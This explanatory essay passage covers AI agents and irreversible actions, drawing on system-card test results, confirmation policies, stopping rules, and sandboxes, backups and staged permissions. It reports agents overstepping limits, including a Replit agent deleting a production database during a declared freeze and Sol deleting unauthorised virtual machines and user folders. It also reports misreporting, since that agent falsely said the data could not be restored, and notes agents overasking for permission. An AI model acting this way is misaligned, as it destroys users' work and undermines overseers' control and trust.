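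The next family of models, released in July 2026, did slightly worse at avoiding destruction. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.83, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5 in the same round of tests. The smaller Terra and Luna scored 0.81 and 0.73. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be cautious, but it trained this family to work more independently without them. OpenAI deliberately placed vulnerable user data in the agent's way, so these scores do not mean that Sol destroys data in 17 per cent of ordinary tasks.

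An agent could avoid all destruction by doing nothing, so OpenAI also measured how often each model preserved the data and completed the task correctly. Sol and GPT-5.5 each did both 44 per cent of the time. This means that about 39 per cent of the time, Sol left the data intact but failed the task.

### Asking before acting

Besides deleting files, an agent that works in a browser can take other irreversible actions, such as buying something, sending a message or disclosing private data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and easily confused resources. Every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the agent must stop and get the user's approval. The table shows how often each unwanted outcome occurred for Sol and its successor, Astra.

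| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Disclosure of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four fifths. A purchase is just as hard to reverse whether or not the policy mentions it, so Sol was evidently not weighing irreversibility well on its own. The policy may have worked simply as an order. Sol may also have learned from it that the user was available and willing to answer questions, and so could have been responding to the value of asking. The test cannot separate these two explanations.

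Astra did much better than Sol even without the policy. OpenAI says it trained Astra both to be careful with consequential actions and to follow a confirmation policy, so the improvement is at least partly a trained habit. The zeros for destructive actions are encouraging, but OpenAI warns that the absence of failures in its tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

Sol appeared safer in an earlier test of whether models ask for confirmation, scoring 0.98 on financial transactions and 0.99 on high-stakes messages with the policy in place. The workplace tests were deliberately harder, and their results suggest that an agent that asks before making a purchase can still fail to identify when an ambiguous task requires confirmation.

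Agents can also fail by asking for permission too often. OpenAI has a separate evaluation for agents that avoid work by asking for permission when the task is already clear and no rule requires them to ask. An agent that always asked would score well on a test of caution but poorly on this evaluation.

### Waiting and stopping

There is much less evidence on whether language models wait for the right length of time. OpenAI's tests record whether an agent asked or preserved data, but they do not compare its choice with an optimal rule that balances the value of information against the losses from delay. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a paper on how tool-using agents fail, cites newer benchmarks that come closer to measuring this. They include AgentAbstain, which tests whether agents know when not to act, and HiL-Bench, which tests whether they know when to ask for help.

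A stricter test would give the agent known odds and costs, as Oprea and colleagues did with their students, and then vary one of them without changing the instructions. For example, an agent that asks its user because of option value should ask less often once the user has a reliable backup, or once it learns that the user knows nothing about the files. An agent that asks only out of habit would ask equally often in every version.

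*Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) does use an optimal rule, but to decide when a program should stop requesting answers from a language model. The program can request several answers to the same question, score them and keep the best, though each answer takes computing time. The paper treats this decision as a version of Pandora's Box, a problem in which a person pays to open boxes containing random prizes and may keep the best prize.

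If the person knows the distribution of prizes, she should stop as soon as her best prize reaches a value τ, where

E[max(v − τ, 0)] = c

Here v is the next prize, c is the cost of opening a box, and τ is the value at which the expected improvement from one more box equals its cost. If answers have scores between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and each answer costs 0.02, the program should stop once it has an answer scoring at least 0.8. If each answer costs 0.08, it should stop at 0.6.

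The paper studies the harder case in which the program does not know the distribution, so each answer also helps it judge whether another is worth getting. This problem is only distantly related to an agent's decision to delete a database, because the program can go back to an earlier answer at any time and loses only computing time by continuing. The stopping rule also comes from outside the model, so the results do not show whether a language model would stop at the right point by itself.

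### Deletions outside the laboratory

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose service writes and runs programs from plain-English requests. According to his public posts, he had declared a freeze on changes and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without his permission. The agent still deleted the production database, which held the application's live records on about 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies.

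The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway and got it back. The deletion was reversible, but he might have lost the records for good if he had believed the agent. An agent that misjudges which actions people can undo may take irreversible ones carelessly, and may also discourage people from attempting a recovery that would work.

Lemkin had clearly told the agent what he wanted. The agent later described the deletion as a panicked reaction, but a language model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of what caused its earlier output. The instruction alone did not prevent the deletion, but the incident is not evidence that the agent had an incentive to delete the data.

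A case from OpenAI's internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol is easier to interpret. A user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines (simulated computers on a shared server). When Sol could not find them where it looked, it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working files. It later acknowledged that the user might have lost unsaved work on one of the machines. OpenAI attributes such behaviour to eagerness to finish the task and an assumption that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed, and suspects that Sol's greater persistence contributed.

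Sol selected the wrong machines and then carried out its plan, which was more than a slip in a command. It could have asked the user in one message, and the user could have answered easily. Training that rewards finished tasks could produce this kind of persistence without giving the agent any lasting goal of its own. OpenAI says severe cases were more common than with GPT-5.5 but still rare.

In July 2026, developers outside OpenAI reported that Sol had deleted their files. Willison (2026) quotes an explanation by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the team behind OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Most often, Sol tried to create a temporary folder by changing HOME, a setting that tells programs where to find the user's personal folder, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake. This usually happened when the user had given Codex full access to the computer, without a sandbox (a restricted area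 for running the agent's commands) or automatic review.

*The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) collects some of the developers' accounts. Matt Shumer, who runs OthersideAI, reported losing nearly all the files on his Mac during a clean-up task. Another developer, Bruno Lemos, said he lost a production database after Sol ran destructive tests on its own initiative. Sottiaux's explanation may fit Shumer's loss, but Lemos's account describes a deliberate step with a foreseeable risk.

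Vaughan found no reported deletions by agents that were in a sandbox or had to seek approval. This is plausible because a sandbox can keep an agent out of the user's personal folder whatever the model does. But the accounts come from a few people who chose to post them and do not include how many people used each setting, so they cannot be used to calculate how much a sandbox reduces the risk.

### Restoring reversibility or buying information

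After the Replit incident, the company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan without making changes. After the deletions by Sol, eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* recommended backups, tighter access and separate approval for deletions. These measures either make an action easier to undo or provide information before the agent takes it.

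A backup makes an agent's mistakes easier to undo, just as cheaper restoration would make it easier to undo development of the valley. Suppose an agent makes 200 changes a day, and one in 1,000 would destroy work that takes ten hours to redo. The expected loss is 0.6 minutes per change. If a person spends half a minute approving each change and catches every mistake, approval is only just worthwhile, and it takes 100 minutes of her day. If she catches 80 per cent of the mistakes, approval saves 0.48 minutes per change but takes 0.5, so she should stop. With a backup that restores the work in ten minutes, the expected loss falls to 0.01 minutes per change, and approval would not be worth her time even if she caught every mistake.

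Approval is more valuable if the agent asks only about risky changes. If the riskiest 5 per cent of changes included 90 per cent of the destructive ones, asking a perfect reviewer about only those would take an average of 0.025 minutes per change and save 0.54 minutes. Approval is also the better protection for actions that a backup cannot reverse, such as sending a message or disclosing private data. In OpenAI's workplace tests, such actions were among the failures that remained even with the confirmation policy.

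A trial run is often quicker than asking a person. Before deleting anything, the agent can list the files its command would remove, which takes seconds and would probably expose a command aimed at someone's personal folder. The list alone would not have stopped Sol from deleting the wrong virtual machines, because Sol had intended to delete them, so someone else would have had to read it.

Companies can also widen an agent's permissions in stages. OpenAI runs Codex in a sandbox by default, with network access off and file edits limited to the current project, and users can approve wider access. The early stages limit the damage and let the company learn how often the agent fails, though rare failures take time to measure. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent destroys data less than once in 1,000 changes, a company would need to see about 3,000 changes without a failure, which takes 15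 days at 200 changes a day. The result is useful only if the real work resembles the trial.

### Does irreversibility make tasks resist automation?

Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, argues that some tasks resist reliable automation even though people do them entirely on computers. Examples include planning a patient's cancer treatment and deciding whether to remove a political post. "Metis" is a Greek word for practical knowledge that depends on context. Li lists irreversible consequences as one of five characteristics of these tasks. The others are dependence on human relationships, rules open to interpretation, opponents who adapt, and the need for a particular person to be accountable.

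Li argues, drawing partly on Arrow and Fisher and on Dixit and Pindyck, that systems that maximise expected value commit too early because they treat each decision as a single calculation and ignore the value of waiting. But the option theories are themselves calculations of expected value. A system can maximise expected value without making that mistake if it counts waiting among its options, as the valley's owner does.

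The criticism does apply to a system whose designers let it choose only between acting now and never acting, or reward it mainly for finishing tasks. Sol's deletion of the wrong machines may be an example of the second case. But these are faults in how people build or train a system, and Li presents the five characteristics as properties of the tasks. Astra made far fewer unauthorised transactions than Sol in the same tests, although the transactions were no easier to reverse.

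Li also gives a $500 million algorithmic trade as an example of pure irreversibility, yet classifies high-frequency market-making, in which computers constantly buy and sell securities, as a task that AI does reliably. Irreversibility alone is therefore not enough to prevent automation. Li also makes a more plausible claim, that the tasks most resistant to automation combine at least three of the five characteristics, but this leaves open how much irreversibility adds to the others.

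Market-making may be easier to automate because most trades are small and a firm can usually offset one with another at some cost. But automation can be dangerous when losses build up quickly. Li cites Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a dormant algorithm started running again. The case supports limiting how much an automated system can lose before someone intervenes, though it does not show that software cannot make markets.

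Li's distinction between missing information and conflicting interpretations also weakens the appeal to option value. If a family disagrees about what a good outcome would be for a dying patient, more medical data may not resolve the disagreement. Waiting then has quasi-option value only if the family's discussions or other events in the meantime could change the decision. The case for leaving the decision to people rests mainly on their authority to make it and their responsibility for the result, so it would hold even if the treatment were reversible.

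Li's argument is stronger on human review. People tend to accept a computer's recommendation uncritically, so a person who approves an agent's proposals may catch fewer mistakes than its designers expect. Li recommends that people lead such tasks and use AI for support. This is sensible when a choice cannot be reversed and a reviewer cannot judge it without redoing most of the work, because approval would then add delay and provide little information. For many file changes, a backup is a much easier solution. Li accepts that tasks can become easier to automate over time, and gives simple tax preparation as an example.
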